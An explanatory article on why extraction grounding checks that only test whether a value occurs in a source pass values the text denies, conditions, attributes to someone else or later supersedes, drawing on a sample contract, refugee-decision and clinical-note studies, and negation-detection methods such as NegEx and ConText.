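# Extracted values found inside negated, hypothetical or superseded source passages

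## What a grounding check tests and what assertion adds

Structured extraction turns a document into a fixed set of fields. A schema lists the fields and describes what belongs in each, and a program, now usually a large language model, reads the document and fills them in. A hospital might want the diagnosis and the dose from a clinical note, and a law firm the fee and the renewal date from a contract. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 370 business documents, defines the task as mapping a document and a schema to structured data plus evidence. It requires a null, an explicitly empty value, for any field the document leaves unanswered.

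Language models sometimes return values that appear nowhere in the document. Developers guard against this with a grounding check, which is any test of whether the source document supports an extracted value. The evidence is a source span, the stretch of document text offered in support of the value. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) explains that Google's extraction library LangExtract maps every extracted item to its exact character offsets, so that a reader can see the passage highlighted in the original. The simplest grounding check is a presence check, which tests only whether the value or its quoted passage occurs in the document. It catches invented values, but it accepts values that are negated, conditional, attributed to somebody else, struck out or later replaced in the document.

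### Five wrong values in one agreement

Here is an invented agreement, short enough to check by eye.

> **Service agreement of 1 March 2025 between Alder Clinic (the Customer) and Birch Systems (the Supplier)**
>
> 1. The Customer shall pay a fee of ~~€4,000~~ €4,500 a month.
> 2. If the Customer orders weekend support, the fee is €6,200 a month.
> 3. The Supplier's standard fee of €5,000 a month does not apply.
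> 4. Before signature, a sales agent said to the Customer, "The fee is €3,900 a month."
> 5. The renewal date, by which the parties may extend this agreement in writing, is 1 March 2026.
> 6. This agreement does not renew automatically.
>
> **Amendment of 1 September 2025.** The renewal date in clause 5 is now 1 June 2026.

The schema has three fields: the monthly fee that the Customer owes, the renewal date in force, and whether the agreement renews automatically. The right answers are €4,500 (nothing in the document shows an order for weekend support), 1 June 2026, and no. An extractor could also come back with any of these:

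| Wrong value | Source span | How the document treats the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fee: €5,000 | Clause 3 | Denies it |
| Fee: €6,200 | Clause 2 | Makes it depend on an order |
| Fee: €3,900 | Clause 4 | Attributes it to a sales agent |
| Fee: €4,000 | Clause 1 | Strikes it out in favour of €4,500 |
| Renewal date: 1 March 2026 | Clause 5 | States it, then replaces it in the amendment |

Assertion status is how a text presents a statement: affirmed, denied, possible, conditional, hypothetical or attributed to someone else. Researchers who work on clinical notes use similar classes for symptoms and diagnoses. Assertion status often depends on a cue, a word such as "not", "if" or "may", and on the cue's scope, the text whose meaning it changes. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) mark scope with brackets: "I do not [call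 customer service often]."

Scope is harder to find than that example suggests. It can come before the cue, as in clause 3, which denies the €5,000 to the left of "not". A "not" close to a value may also have nothing to do with that value. *AWARE-FX* (Wang, 2026), a study of how Hong Kong companies disclose currency hedging, gives the example of a hedge that "does not qualify for hedge accounting". The negation covers only the accounting treatment, so the hedge itself may well exist. A filter that discarded every span containing "not" would lose such cases.

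Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small language models could identify the scope of a negation, with the cue already marked and ten worked examples in the prompt. The better model, Qwen3-4B, got 76.0% of sentences right when it had to copy out the words in the scope, but only 32.6% when it had to give just the last of those words. A model can therefore find a scope in one answer format and miss it in another. Because the scores evidently depend partly on the format, and commercial systems now use far larger models, they are a poor guide to how often a current extractor misreads a negation.

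### A substring check passes all five

The documentation of LangStruct, a Python library for extraction, includes a short validation function that makes a good plain example of a presence check. For each field, the function takes the extracted value and the source spans recorded for it. A field without a span counts as an error. Otherwise the function puts value and span into lower case and looks for the one inside the other:

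`str(value).lower() in span.text.lower()`

One match in any span is enough. If no field produces an error, the program prints "All sources validated successfully!"

Suppose five runs of an extractor each return one wrong value from the table, as text, with the clause as its span. Clause 2 contains "€6,200", clause 3 contains "€5,000", clause 4 contains "€3,900" and clause 5 contains "1 March 2026". Clause 1 contains "€4,000", and if the conversion to plain text has dropped the line through that figure, the function receives "a fee of €4,000 €4,500 a month". All five values pass. The comparison doesn't use the surrounding words, so the values would also pass with longer spans that included the "if" or the "not".

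A different way of matching does not help either. Instructor is another extraction library, and its *Citation Extraction with CitationMixin* describes a component that checks quotations. By default, the component tolerates up to five character errors, to allow for small copying mistakes. Deleting "not" and the space after it takes four, so a model could misquote clause 3 as "The Supplier's standard fee of €5,000 a month does apply" and stay within the tolerance. The component would then replace the misquotation with the clause's exact wording, including "not", without comparing it with the extracted fee.

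LinkML's *How It Works*, the documentation of a validator for quotations from scientific papers, rejects fuzzy matching on principle. The validator allows an ellipsis and matches the text on either side of it separately, so "standard fee of €5,000 a month ... apply" would pass as well. Both projects acknowledge the limit of their checks. LinkML's validator "only verifies text existence", and Instructor's component validates quotes, not the accuracy of the extracted facts.

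### Occurrence, assertion and precedence

A document supports a value if the value occurs in it, the passage containing the value asserts it, and that passage prevails over the rest of the document. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the next. The figure €6,200 occurs in clause 2, but clause 2 does not assert that it is the fee. Clause 5 asserts the date 1 March 2026 unconditionally, but the amendment prevails over clause 5. Of all the fees and renewal dates in the agreement, only €4,500 and 1 June 2026 meet all three conditions.

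Philosophers distinguished occurrence from assertion long before extractors existed. In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) credits the logician Gottlob Frege with observing that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be the same proposition. The words "the fee is €6,200 a month" have the same content in clause 2 as they would alone, but because of the "if", the clause does not claim that they are true.

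Geach also argues that, apart from a few special phrases, ordinary language has no expression that regularly marks an assertion. Readers of non-fiction instead presume that the author means a sentence as true if it stands alone and is not part of a longer sentence. This is why short source spans are risky. The last six words of clause 2, taken alone, read as a flat statement of the fee. Geach describes the same mistake in conversation, where a listener who doesn't hear the "if" takes the clause for an assertion. The special phrases matter for reported speech. According to Geach, a writer who reports that someone "has pointed out" something also asserts it. If the parties had written in clause 4 that the sales agent *pointed out* that the fee was €3,900, they would have endorsed the figure, but they wrote "said", so they have not.

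In Wang's data, a search of 24,909 annual reports for professional hedging terms returned 543,527 passages. A set of rules classified only 29.0% of them as candidates for positive evidence of hedging. Another 67.2% were classified as context, such as a discussion of currency risk or accounting policy, and just 1.3% as explicit statements of non-use. No human readers made these classifications, but if they are roughly right, a check that looked only for negation would miss most of the passages that mention hedging without asserting it.

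A support check tests whether the quoted passage gives reason to accept the value for that field. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, demand both things of a passage, that it exist in the document and that it support the value. The usual test of support is entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that must be true if the text is true. To apply it, one writes the value out as a statement and compares it with the span:

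- Clause 3 contradicts "The monthly fee is €5,000."
- Clauses 2 and 4 neither entail nor contradict their statements, since the Customer may or may not have ordered weekend support, and the sales agent may have been right or wrong.
- Clause 1 depends on whether the line through €4,000 survived the conversion to text. If it did not, no test on the words alone can recover it.
- Clause 5, read alone, entails "The renewal date is 1 March 2026."

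So a sound entailment test rejects three of the wrong values, may reject a fourth, and accepts the old date. That last error comes from the missing amendment, not the test, because the clause does entail the statement.

One remedy is to compare the value with more text, up to the whole agreement. It also helps to keep the value's condition attached to it. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out that breaking a text into small facts often removes context needed to verify them. In their system, *TriQua*, which checks each fact against retrieved references, a basic statement can carry qualifiers. Clause 2 could then become a fee of €6,200 with the qualifier "if the Customer orders weekend support". A schema with a single slot for the fee cannot store that qualifier.

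A check that reads the whole agreement still finds two renewal dates. To choose between them, it needs a precedence rule, which determines which of several conflicting passages prevails. Here the rule is that an amendment prevails over the clause it amends, but real contracts often need more elaborate rules. Taking the latest mention is a bad substitute for a precedence rule. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models handle facts that change, treats a later record as a replacement only if it gives a different current value "under the task's precedence rule", so a later record that confirms the old value or concerns another attribute is not a replacement.

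The date 1 March 2026 is now a superseded value, one that the document once stated and has since replaced, corrected or withdrawn. It is still the correct answer to the historical question of what renewal date the parties first agreed. Zhou and colleagues asked their models historical questions as well as current ones.

### Mention fields, fact fields and evidence for "no"

Whether a value is an error also depends on the field. A mention field records what the text names, while a fact field records what the text asserts to be true. If the schema had a field for "all monthly amounts named in the agreement", then €6,200, €5,000 and €3,900 would belong in it along with €4,500, and a presence check would be nearly all the checking it needed. Goel and Kiraly's demonstration of LangExtract uses mention fields. Their prompt requests characters, emotions and relationships in order of appearance from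 a sentence about Juliet gazing at the stars, "her heart aching for Romeo". Romeo belongs in the output because the sentence names him, whether or not he is present in the scene. Problems arise when a schema's designer intends "fee" as a fact field but checks it as a mention field.

A negated span can be the right evidence for a fact field. The correct answer for automatic renewal is "no", and clause 6 proves it. Geach's view that rejecting a proposition means asserting its negation fits well here, since clause 6 asserts that the agreement will not renew by itself.

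LangStruct's function handles this field badly. If the program stores the answer as the Boolean value `False`, the function searches clause 6 for the string "false", does not find it, and reports an error. It has then accepted five wrong answers and rejected a right one. If the program stores the answer as "no", the function accepts it only because "no" matches the start of "not", as it would match the start of "notice".

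Empty fields raise a similar problem. Suppose the parties had signed clause 3 and no other clause about money. The fee should then be null, with clause 3 as the best evidence for that, but an extractor might still return €5,000. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) count any value returned in place of a correct null as a hallucination in their *ExtractBench*, which is separate from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. They explain the term as information that the model fabricated and that is not in the source. €5,000 is in the source, so the label would fit an invented figure but not this copied one. The difference matters when choosing a check, because a presence check stops invented values but passes copied ones.

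Wang's system keeps statements of non-use as a separate category of evidence. A company that writes that it "does not use" derivatives has disclosed more than one that never mentions them. But a denial in one place does not rule out an affirmation in another, so *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole clinical note before accepting that a symptom is absent.

### Precision, recall and F1

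Three measures recur in studies of extraction. Suppose a batch of contracts states ten fees, and a program returns eight values, six of them right. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the values to be found that the program did find, 6/10 or 60%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

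F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures. With perfect precision and a recall of 10%, it is only 0.18.

The same measures apply to a check when the wrong values are the items to find. LangStruct's function flagged none of the five wrong values above, so its recall on them is zero. A check that flagged every value would have perfect recall but would be useless, because it wouldn't distinguish wrong values from correct ones.

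In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) implemented the presence check and the support check as separate functions, so the two can be compared on real text. They extracted 39,964 statements, each with a quoted passage as evidence, from 2,000 climate-science papers. A language model judged 94.05% of the raw statements correct, compared with 94.38% after the presence check alone and 98.86% after the support check alone. The number of wrong statements fell from roughly 2,380 to 2,160 with the presence check alone and to 370 with the support check alone, so the presence check caught about 9% of them and the support check about 84%.

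The support check also discarded many correct statements. It threw out 7,528, of which some 5,500 were correct by the same judge's verdicts, so its precision as a detector was about 27%. Acharya and colleagues used a model as the judge throughout, but people broadly agreed with it. On a sample, the majority of three human annotators accepted 625 of the 631 statements that had survived the full pipeline. The presence check kept out 845 statements that would otherwise have entered the finished database with evidence that the program could not match to any passage in the paper.

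## Checking quoted passages from refugee decisions

A refugee decision is a tribunal's written ruling on whether somebody qualifies for protection. It contains facts that a program can extract, such as the hearing date and the judge's name, but it also recounts what the claimant alleged, which hearings did not take place and what the tribunal did not believe. Barrow and colleagues tested SafePassage on Canadian refugee decisions. The system combines a presence check with a support check, so it should handle negated values better than a substring search. The size of the improvement depends on whether the text passed to the support check still contains the "not".

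### Copy, align, score

In the first step, a language model fills in the schema and copies a passage from the document as evidence for each value. For a hearing on 17 January 2012, the passage might be "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012".

The second step looks for that passage in the document. An exact search would reject too many good quotations, because the models in the study often miscopied them. The best model, o4-mini, made copying errors in roughly 5% of its extractions, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, in 42%. The models corrected misspellings and scanning errors, added or dropped whole words, and in one case wrote the French "chambres" where the document had "chamb ers".

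Barrow and colleagues therefore use Smith-Waterman alignment, a method that biologists developed in 1981 to compare molecular sequences. It awards points for matching characters, deducts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch of the quotation and the stretch of the document that together reach the highest total. Neither stretch has to be complete. If the best alignment is *L* characters long and *M* of them match, the score is

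s = M / L

The program keeps an extraction if *s* is at least 0.6.

The third step tests whether the aligned span supports the extracted value. The program turns the value into a short label, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and passes it to a scorer along with the span, in the document's wording rather than the model's. The scorer can be an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the span entails the label, or a large language model, which reasons briefly and then answers "supports" or "insufficient".

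### What the scorers caught

The test used the first 1,000 documents of AsyLex, a collection of Canadian refugee decisions. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta extracted dates, places, organisations, judges' names and the type of hearing. Barrow and colleagues then labelled 1,500 of the extracted values by hand. Recall here is the share of unsupported values that a scorer flagged.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
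|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, untuned | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| Entailment model, tuned on the language model's labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| Entailment model, tuned on human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| Large language model (GPT-4.1) | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| Entailment model, tuned on both sets of labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

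The best performer is a small encoder, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. It was trained first on about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 and then on 500 human labels, which took about two hours to collect. It costs roughly one two-thousandth as much per value as GPT-4.1. *InFi-Check* (2026) also found that tuned models did better. Its two tuned checkers caught 91% and 93% of hallucinated texts, while the best model prompted with one example caught 60%. Some of the SafePassage encoder's advantage comes from training on the same fields and the same kind of document as in the test, and it can't have learned much about constructions that were rare in its training labels.

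The untuned model probably did so badly because entailment models learn from pairs of sentences, and a labelled value such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" is not a sentence. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used an untuned model of the same family to detect wrong answers to questions, and it reached an F1 of 0.725. Its false alarms were bare answers such as "two", which gave it too little to confirm. Half of their answers were wrong by design, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, so the comparison with 0.253 is only rough.

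Even the best scorer missed one in seven unsupported values. o4-mini's extractions contained about one unsupported value for every two documents. If the scorer had the same recall on those extractions, it would miss about one unsupported value for every fourteen documents.

Barrow and colleagues do not report separate results for negated or superseded passages. Most of the errors they print come from cover sheets, where a heading such as "date(s) of hearing" appears next to a date and a negation would be unusual. The F1 of 0.891 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles values that a passage denies, but the method is simple enough to try by hand on such a value.

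### Aligning a quotation that has lost its "not"

Suppose a decision contains the words "hearing was not held on June 19" and the model copies them as "hearing was held on June 19". The quotation has 27 characters, and the missing "not" and its space make 4 more:

```
quotation:  hearing was ----held on June 19
document:   hearing was not held on June 19
```

All 27 characters match in an alignment of 31, so the score is 27/31, or 0.87. That passes easily.

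The algorithm might also start the alignment after "not". Then it covers only "held on June 19" and the space before it, all 16 characters match, and the score is 1.0. At one point per match, the long alignment gets 27 points minus the gap penalty and the short one gets 16, so the algorithm chooses the short one when the penalty exceeds 11 points.

The quotation passes with either alignment, but the scorer receives different text. With the long alignment, it gets the document's wording, including the "not", and can still reject the date. This is a strength of SafePassage, since a system that kept the model's own quotation would have lost that word. The short alignment has a perfect score but leads to a worse outcome, because the scorer gets only "held on June 19", without the "not".

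A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. At 0.9 the program would reject the score of 0.87, but a 100-character quotation missing its "not" would still pass with 100/104, or 0.96, because one missing word lowers the score less in a longer quotation. At 0.6 even a short quotation can pass with more than "not" missing. If the decision read "hearing was adjourned and not held on June 19", the same 27-character quotation would score exactly 27/45, or 0.6, and pass.

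Models do leave out that much text. On one cover sheet, two dates followed the French heading for "date(s) of hearing". The model quoted the heading and the second date but skipped the 17 characters between them. By the same arithmetic, that quotation scores 35/52, or 0.67.

Other recent systems also accept inexact quotations. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a tool for assessing how new a research paper is, also accepts quotations that score above 0.6. *EvidenT* (2026), an assistant for company documents, compares short runs of words. When too few match, it cuts the passage down to the matching part, which can remove a cue. The financial extractor in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) is more lenient still. If the quotation does not match exactly, the program searches for the number alone, such as "615" from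 "$615 million". A second test then compares the number with the name of the metric, but this does not detect negation, because a negated statement about revenue still 'matches' revenue.

Developers may no longer need to match quotations so loosely. When Acharya and colleagues raised their similarity threshold from 70% to 80%, the share of statements whose evidence failed to match rose only from 6.1% to 7.7%. Excluding evidence from tables and figures, it rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Newer models also copy better. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer clinical questions with word-for-word quotations from medical guidelines. They allowed only formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. More than 94% of quotations passed for eleven of the models, and every quotation passed for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

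If a model usually copies passages exactly, a developer can require an exact match, forbid ellipses and send the few failures to a person. Badly scanned documents are an exception, because a mismatch there often means the model has corrected the text without flagging the change.

### Quotations that stop before the cue

Exact copying doesn't help if the copied passage leaves out the cue. In their extraction prompt, Barrow and colleagues ask for a passage that proves the value but is also minimal ("entity plus one or two neighboring words"). Given "The hearing was not held on June 19", the model can return "held on June 19", which gets an alignment score of 1.0 even though it omits "not".

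The scorer receives only the aligned span, so even a flawless scorer could not detect the negation. Conditions are even more likely to be lost, because the "if" is often at the other end of the sentence. The same instruction could extract "resume on July 3" from "If counsel is available, the hearing will resume on July 3".

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) also restricts the scorer in this way, using a separate model call to check each interpretive claim against only the cited passage. This restriction is useful because a scorer with the whole document might find support elsewhere and approve a quotation that doesn't support the claim. However, the restricted scorer can't detect a cue that lies outside the quotation.

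A strict scorer might still reject "held on June 19", since those words don't mention a hearing. Entailment models may be stricter here than large language models. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, removed part of the evidence for a statement and asked whether the rest still entailed it. On elementary science facts, an entailment model correctly answered no in 83.5% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67.9% and GPT-4o in 34.4%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill the gaps from their own knowledge. On claims from Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered correctly in 85.3% of cases. A model is unlikely to already know the hearing date in a refugee case, so such a date probably resembles the Wikipedia claims more than the science facts. All these models are now old.

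Current models still quote too little. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its clinical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims. Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues had another model search those sections, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. A clinical sentence often makes several points, so these figures overstate the problem for a single date or name.

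The same study found at most one contradiction for any model, but the judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations. It could not detect a contradiction that depended on the surrounding text, such as a "not" just outside the quotation.

The obvious fix is a longer quotation. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, support improved for most of the models. A developer using SafePassage could also leave the quotation unchanged and have the program pass the scorer the complete sentence or paragraph around it, because the alignment gives the quoted span's position in the document.

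A small entailment model can use only a limited amount of source text. Faujdar and Kadvani varied how much of a source document their model received when it checked summaries. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong text as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC rose from 0.567 with 800 characters of source text to 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200, which exceeded the length the model was built for. A sentence or paragraph from a refugee decision fits within that length, but the complete decision does not.

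### A date inside reported speech

The prompt for SafePassage's language-model scorer contains three worked examples, none of which includes a negation or a condition. One pairs the value "Date: 2025-06-14" with the span "he said they would show up on jun 14, 25" and labels the pair as no hallucination. Another has a claimant mistaken for a judge, and the last has an empty span.

The answer in the date example is right for a mention field such as AsyLex's "Date", which covers every date in the decision, no matter who said it. It would be wrong for a fact field such as "date on which the witnesses appeared", because the span only describes what somebody expected to happen. A model that generalised from the example would accept the date anyway. This could happen often in refugee decisions, because the tribunal usually sets out the claimant's story at length before ruling on which parts it believes.

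*CoVer* (2026), a fact-checking method, makes another model call when evidence seems to support a claim. This call checks whether the support is direct, and rejects evidence that merely quotes a claim or a rumour.

Such a rule can be too strict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines claims on which a fact-checking system gave no verdict although it had all the evidence it needed. In eight of these cases, the verdict was withheld because of a review of who had said what. Seven of those verdicts would have matched the reference answer. The sample is small and consists only of abstentions, so it doesn't show how often the review was useful, but it is a reason to set the rule separately for each field. If the field is "what the claimant alleged", reported speech is the evidence to look for.

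### Tests of model judges on negated text

A model may still overlook a "not" that the span contains. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) introduces NegHalu, a dataset for testing how models judge negated statements. It draws on three existing collections of texts, including answers, dialogue replies and summaries, each labelled faithful or hallucinated. GPT-4o rewrote 6,257 of these texts, adding one "not" to each so that its label flipped. For example, a true statement about the football club Bayern Munich became false, and a false one about the actor Michael Sheen became true.

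The researchers then kept only the pairs for which three further runs of GPT-4o all classified the negation as logical and the new label as correct. That left 1,950 pairs, each with the original text and its negated version. The researchers read all of them and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.

They tested four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On dialogue, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.78 for the original replies to 0.45 for the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. It fell from 0.77 to 0.55 on question answering and from 0.66 to 0.52 on summaries. Accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons across the four models and three tasks.

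The models strongly tended to label any negated statement a hallucination. On the same three tasks, they correctly identified about 82% of the false negated statements but only about 14% of the true ones.

Seo and colleagues tried several remedies, with little success. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the negated texts from these tasks was 0.507 with two worked examples in the prompt, 0.508 with four, and 0.511 with four examples and step-by-step reasoning. Editing the model's weights to store negated facts slightly improved its judgments of negated text, but made its judgments of ordinary text worse on one of the collections.

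NegHalu is limited as evidence about extraction because its models are small and, by the standards of late 2026, old. More importantly, the negation is in the statement under test, not in the source. A judge with the bias that Seo and colleagues found would wrongly reject the true statement "The hearing was not held on June 19", which would be a nuisance for fields whose correct answer is a denial. But this bias does not show that the judge would accept June 19 as the hearing date when the "not" is in the source.

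Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, put the negation in the source. The models read a sentence such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and had to decide whether "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B got 100% of these right and Phi-4 Mini 90.5%. When the source also included two irrelevant sentences, and the test covered every combination of affirmative and negative sentences, they got 98.9% and 89.4%.

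These two were among the better of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tried. Four scored below 60% when the source described a different event from the claim and the right answer was "cannot be determined". Still, even a small model can take account of a "not" in the source, at least when the sentence is short and the source and claim use the same verb. Tribunals write less simply. "The panel is not satisfied that the claimant was in Colombo in May" contains a "not", but it neither affirms nor denies that the claimant was there.

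Evidence on stronger judges is less specific to negation. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in a set of passages and had models answer questions from the altered version. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages, with F1 between 79.7% and 87.9%. These scores may be too low, because a human review of 25 apparent false alarms found that none were real false alarms. The judges caught 84.6% of answers that gave only the false value, but 66.7% of those that gave both the false value and the true one. These figures pool nine kinds of alteration, only one of which was changes to negation or modality (words such as "may" and "must"), so they measure general reliability more than skill with negation.

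*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edited source documents to reverse one claim at a time. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". For every edit they kept, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) judged that the document no longer supported the original claim. Two people checked a sample of 120 edits, and one agreed with the model in 88% of cases, the other in only 58%. The gap between them suggests that the question is hard even for careful readers, perhaps because other sentences in a document can still hint at the original claim.

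The same study tested search tools that compare texts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. These tools ranked the original document above its reversed version in only 52% to 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who replaced the entailment model with a similarity score would therefore have almost no protection against negation.

Prior knowledge can also cause errors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, put questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to models that had correctly answered the version without "not". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. In the open models tested, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of the original answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that even strong judges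 often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they know, though it does not extend this finding to fact verification. A judge could make the same mistake with a document that denies something widely believed. The risk is lower for the date of one claimant's hearing, because the model has no prior belief about it.

A judge can also interpret the evidence correctly and then record the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* lists five cases in which the judge's written reasoning concluded that a claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". Two of the five claims contained a negation. The judge had also marked whether each passage supported or refuted the claim, and those marks agreed with its reasoning. A program that derived the verdict from those marks would have got all five right. SafePassage's language-model scorer also returns its reasoning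 with a one-word label, so a developer could compare the two before trusting the label.

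## Negated, hypothetical and conditional findings in clinical notes

Negated statements are rare on the cover sheets of refugee decisions but common in clinical notes. Doctors record symptoms a patient does not have because their absence can help rule out a disease. In *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) call these findings pertinent negatives. They note that many of the findings doctors mention most often in hospital reports are ones the patient does not have.

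Notes also contain diagnoses that a doctor only suspects, symptoms that would mean the patient should return to hospital, and diseases of the patient's relatives. A researcher who searches for "colon cancer" to recruit patients for a study will therefore retrieve people who have never had it. Search engines of the time could not separate these people from those who had, because most ignored words such as "no" and "not" as too common to index.

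Medical researchers came to treat the problem as a task of its own. One program finds the diseases and symptoms in a note, and another decides the assertion status of each. In 2010 the US research centre i2b2 ran a public challenge on the second step, using hospital discharge summaries. Teams had to put each medical problem into one of six classes:

| Class | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Present | The patient has pneumonia. |
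| Absent | The patient denies chest pain. |
| Possible | We suspect pneumonia. |
| Conditional | She gets short of breath when she climbs stairs. |
| Hypothetical | Return if fever develops. |
| Associated with someone else | Her mother had colon cancer. |

"Conditional" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. A conditional problem is one the patient gets only in certain circumstances. A hypothetical problem may never happen, so a finding that follows "if" usually belongs in the hypothetical class. By this standard, the €6,200 fee for weekend support in the invented service agreement is closer to hypothetical than conditional, because nobody has ordered the support.

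### Finding the cue and its scope by rule

Chapman and colleagues wrote a program called NegEx that needs no grammar and no training. It takes one sentence at a time and works through these steps:

1. It removes the punctuation.
2. It matches the text against a medical vocabulary and turns each disease or symptom into a single unit, so "rectal bleeding" counts as one word.
3. It sets aside phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacterium.
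4. It looks for a cue such as "no", "denies" or "without", and marks a finding as negated if at most five words or findings stand between the cue and it. A few cues, such as "unlikely", apply to findings that come before them.

NegEx classifies findings only as negated or not negated. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) introduced its successor, ConText, in *ConText*, and a larger team extended it in 2009. ConText also covers time and the experiencer, meaning the person who has the condition. *ContextD*, an adaptation for Dutch notes, describes the rules. Every finding starts with three default values: not negated, recent, and belonging to the patient. A cue changes one of these defaults for every finding in its scope, which runs to the end of the sentence if the cue comes before the finding and back to the beginning if it comes after. A termination term such as "but" can end the scope early.

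In the line "denies rectal bleeding; return if fever develops; mother had colon cancer", "denies" signals negation, "if" signals a hypothetical finding and "mother" identifies the experiencer. The software's results depend heavily on whether it treats the line as one sentence or splits it at the semicolons.

| Finding | NegEx, one sentence | NegEx, split | ConText, one sentence | ConText, split |
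|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal bleeding | Negated | Negated | Negated | Negated |
| Fever | Negated | Not negated | Negated, hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Colon cancer | Not negated | Not negated | Negated, hypothetical, someone else's | Someone else's |

In the unsplit line, three units ("rectal bleeding", "return" and "if") separate "denies" from "fever", so NegEx marks the fever as negated. Seven units separate "denies" from "colon cancer", so NegEx does not mark the cancer as negated. Splitting the line corrects the error for fever, but NegEx still cannot mark the fever as hypothetical or the cancer as the mother's. A program that read "not negated" as "present" would record both conditions as the patient's.

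ConText labels all three findings correctly if the line is split into sentences. Otherwise, the scopes of "denies" and "if" both extend to the end of the line, and ConText marks the mother's cancer as negated and hypothetical. Doctors often write in fragments without full stops, so the sentence splitter deserves as much testing as the rules.

Some failures arise from a sentence's meaning rather than its punctuation. Chapman and colleagues give the example "This is not the source of the infection." Only four words separate "not" from "infection", so NegEx marks the infection as negated, although the sentence implies that the patient has one. ConText, which has a longer scope, would make the same mistake. They also compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The sentences have nearly the same structure, but only the first describes a patient with an infection,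 and a program needs to know what "treat" and "detect" mean to tell them apart. In their test, NegEx negated 24 findings because of the word "not", and only 14 of those negations were correct.

Changing the length of a negation's scope fixes some errors but causes others. NegEx wrongly negates the edema (swelling) in "no cyanosis and positive edema". ClarityNLP, a software package that includes ConText, ends a scope at a conjunction. If "and" counted as one of these conjunctions, the program would handle this phrase correctly but fail to negate the edema in "no cyanosis, clubbing and edema".

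The measured scores show the same trade-off. Three physicians judged 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. On negated findings, NegEx had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 77.8%. An older program treated everything between a cue and the end of the sentence as negated. Its recall was higher, at 88.3%, because it handled long lists of denied symptoms, but its precision was only 68.4%. ConText returned to the longer scope and uses termination terms to reduce the number of findings wrongly marked as negated.

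Half of the test sentences contained a negation phrase or something resembling one. In those sentences, the physicians judged only 324 of 604 findings to be absent, with 186 present and 94 unclear. A filter that removed every finding in a sentence with such a phrase would have lost all 186 present findings.

### Trained classifiers

Rules only recognise the cues on their lists. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it can in principle pick up cues that nobody wrote down. van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, trained several encoders on the i2b2 summaries. Each encoder received a whole sentence with markers around one finding and had to choose between present, possible and absent. The researchers then tried the best one, without further training, on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. These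 are its F1 scores:

| Text | Present | Possible | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 discharge summaries | 0.979 | 0.786 | 0.972 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 0.951 | 0.663 | 0.939 |
| MIMIC-III physician letters | 0.929 | 0.593 | 0.892 |
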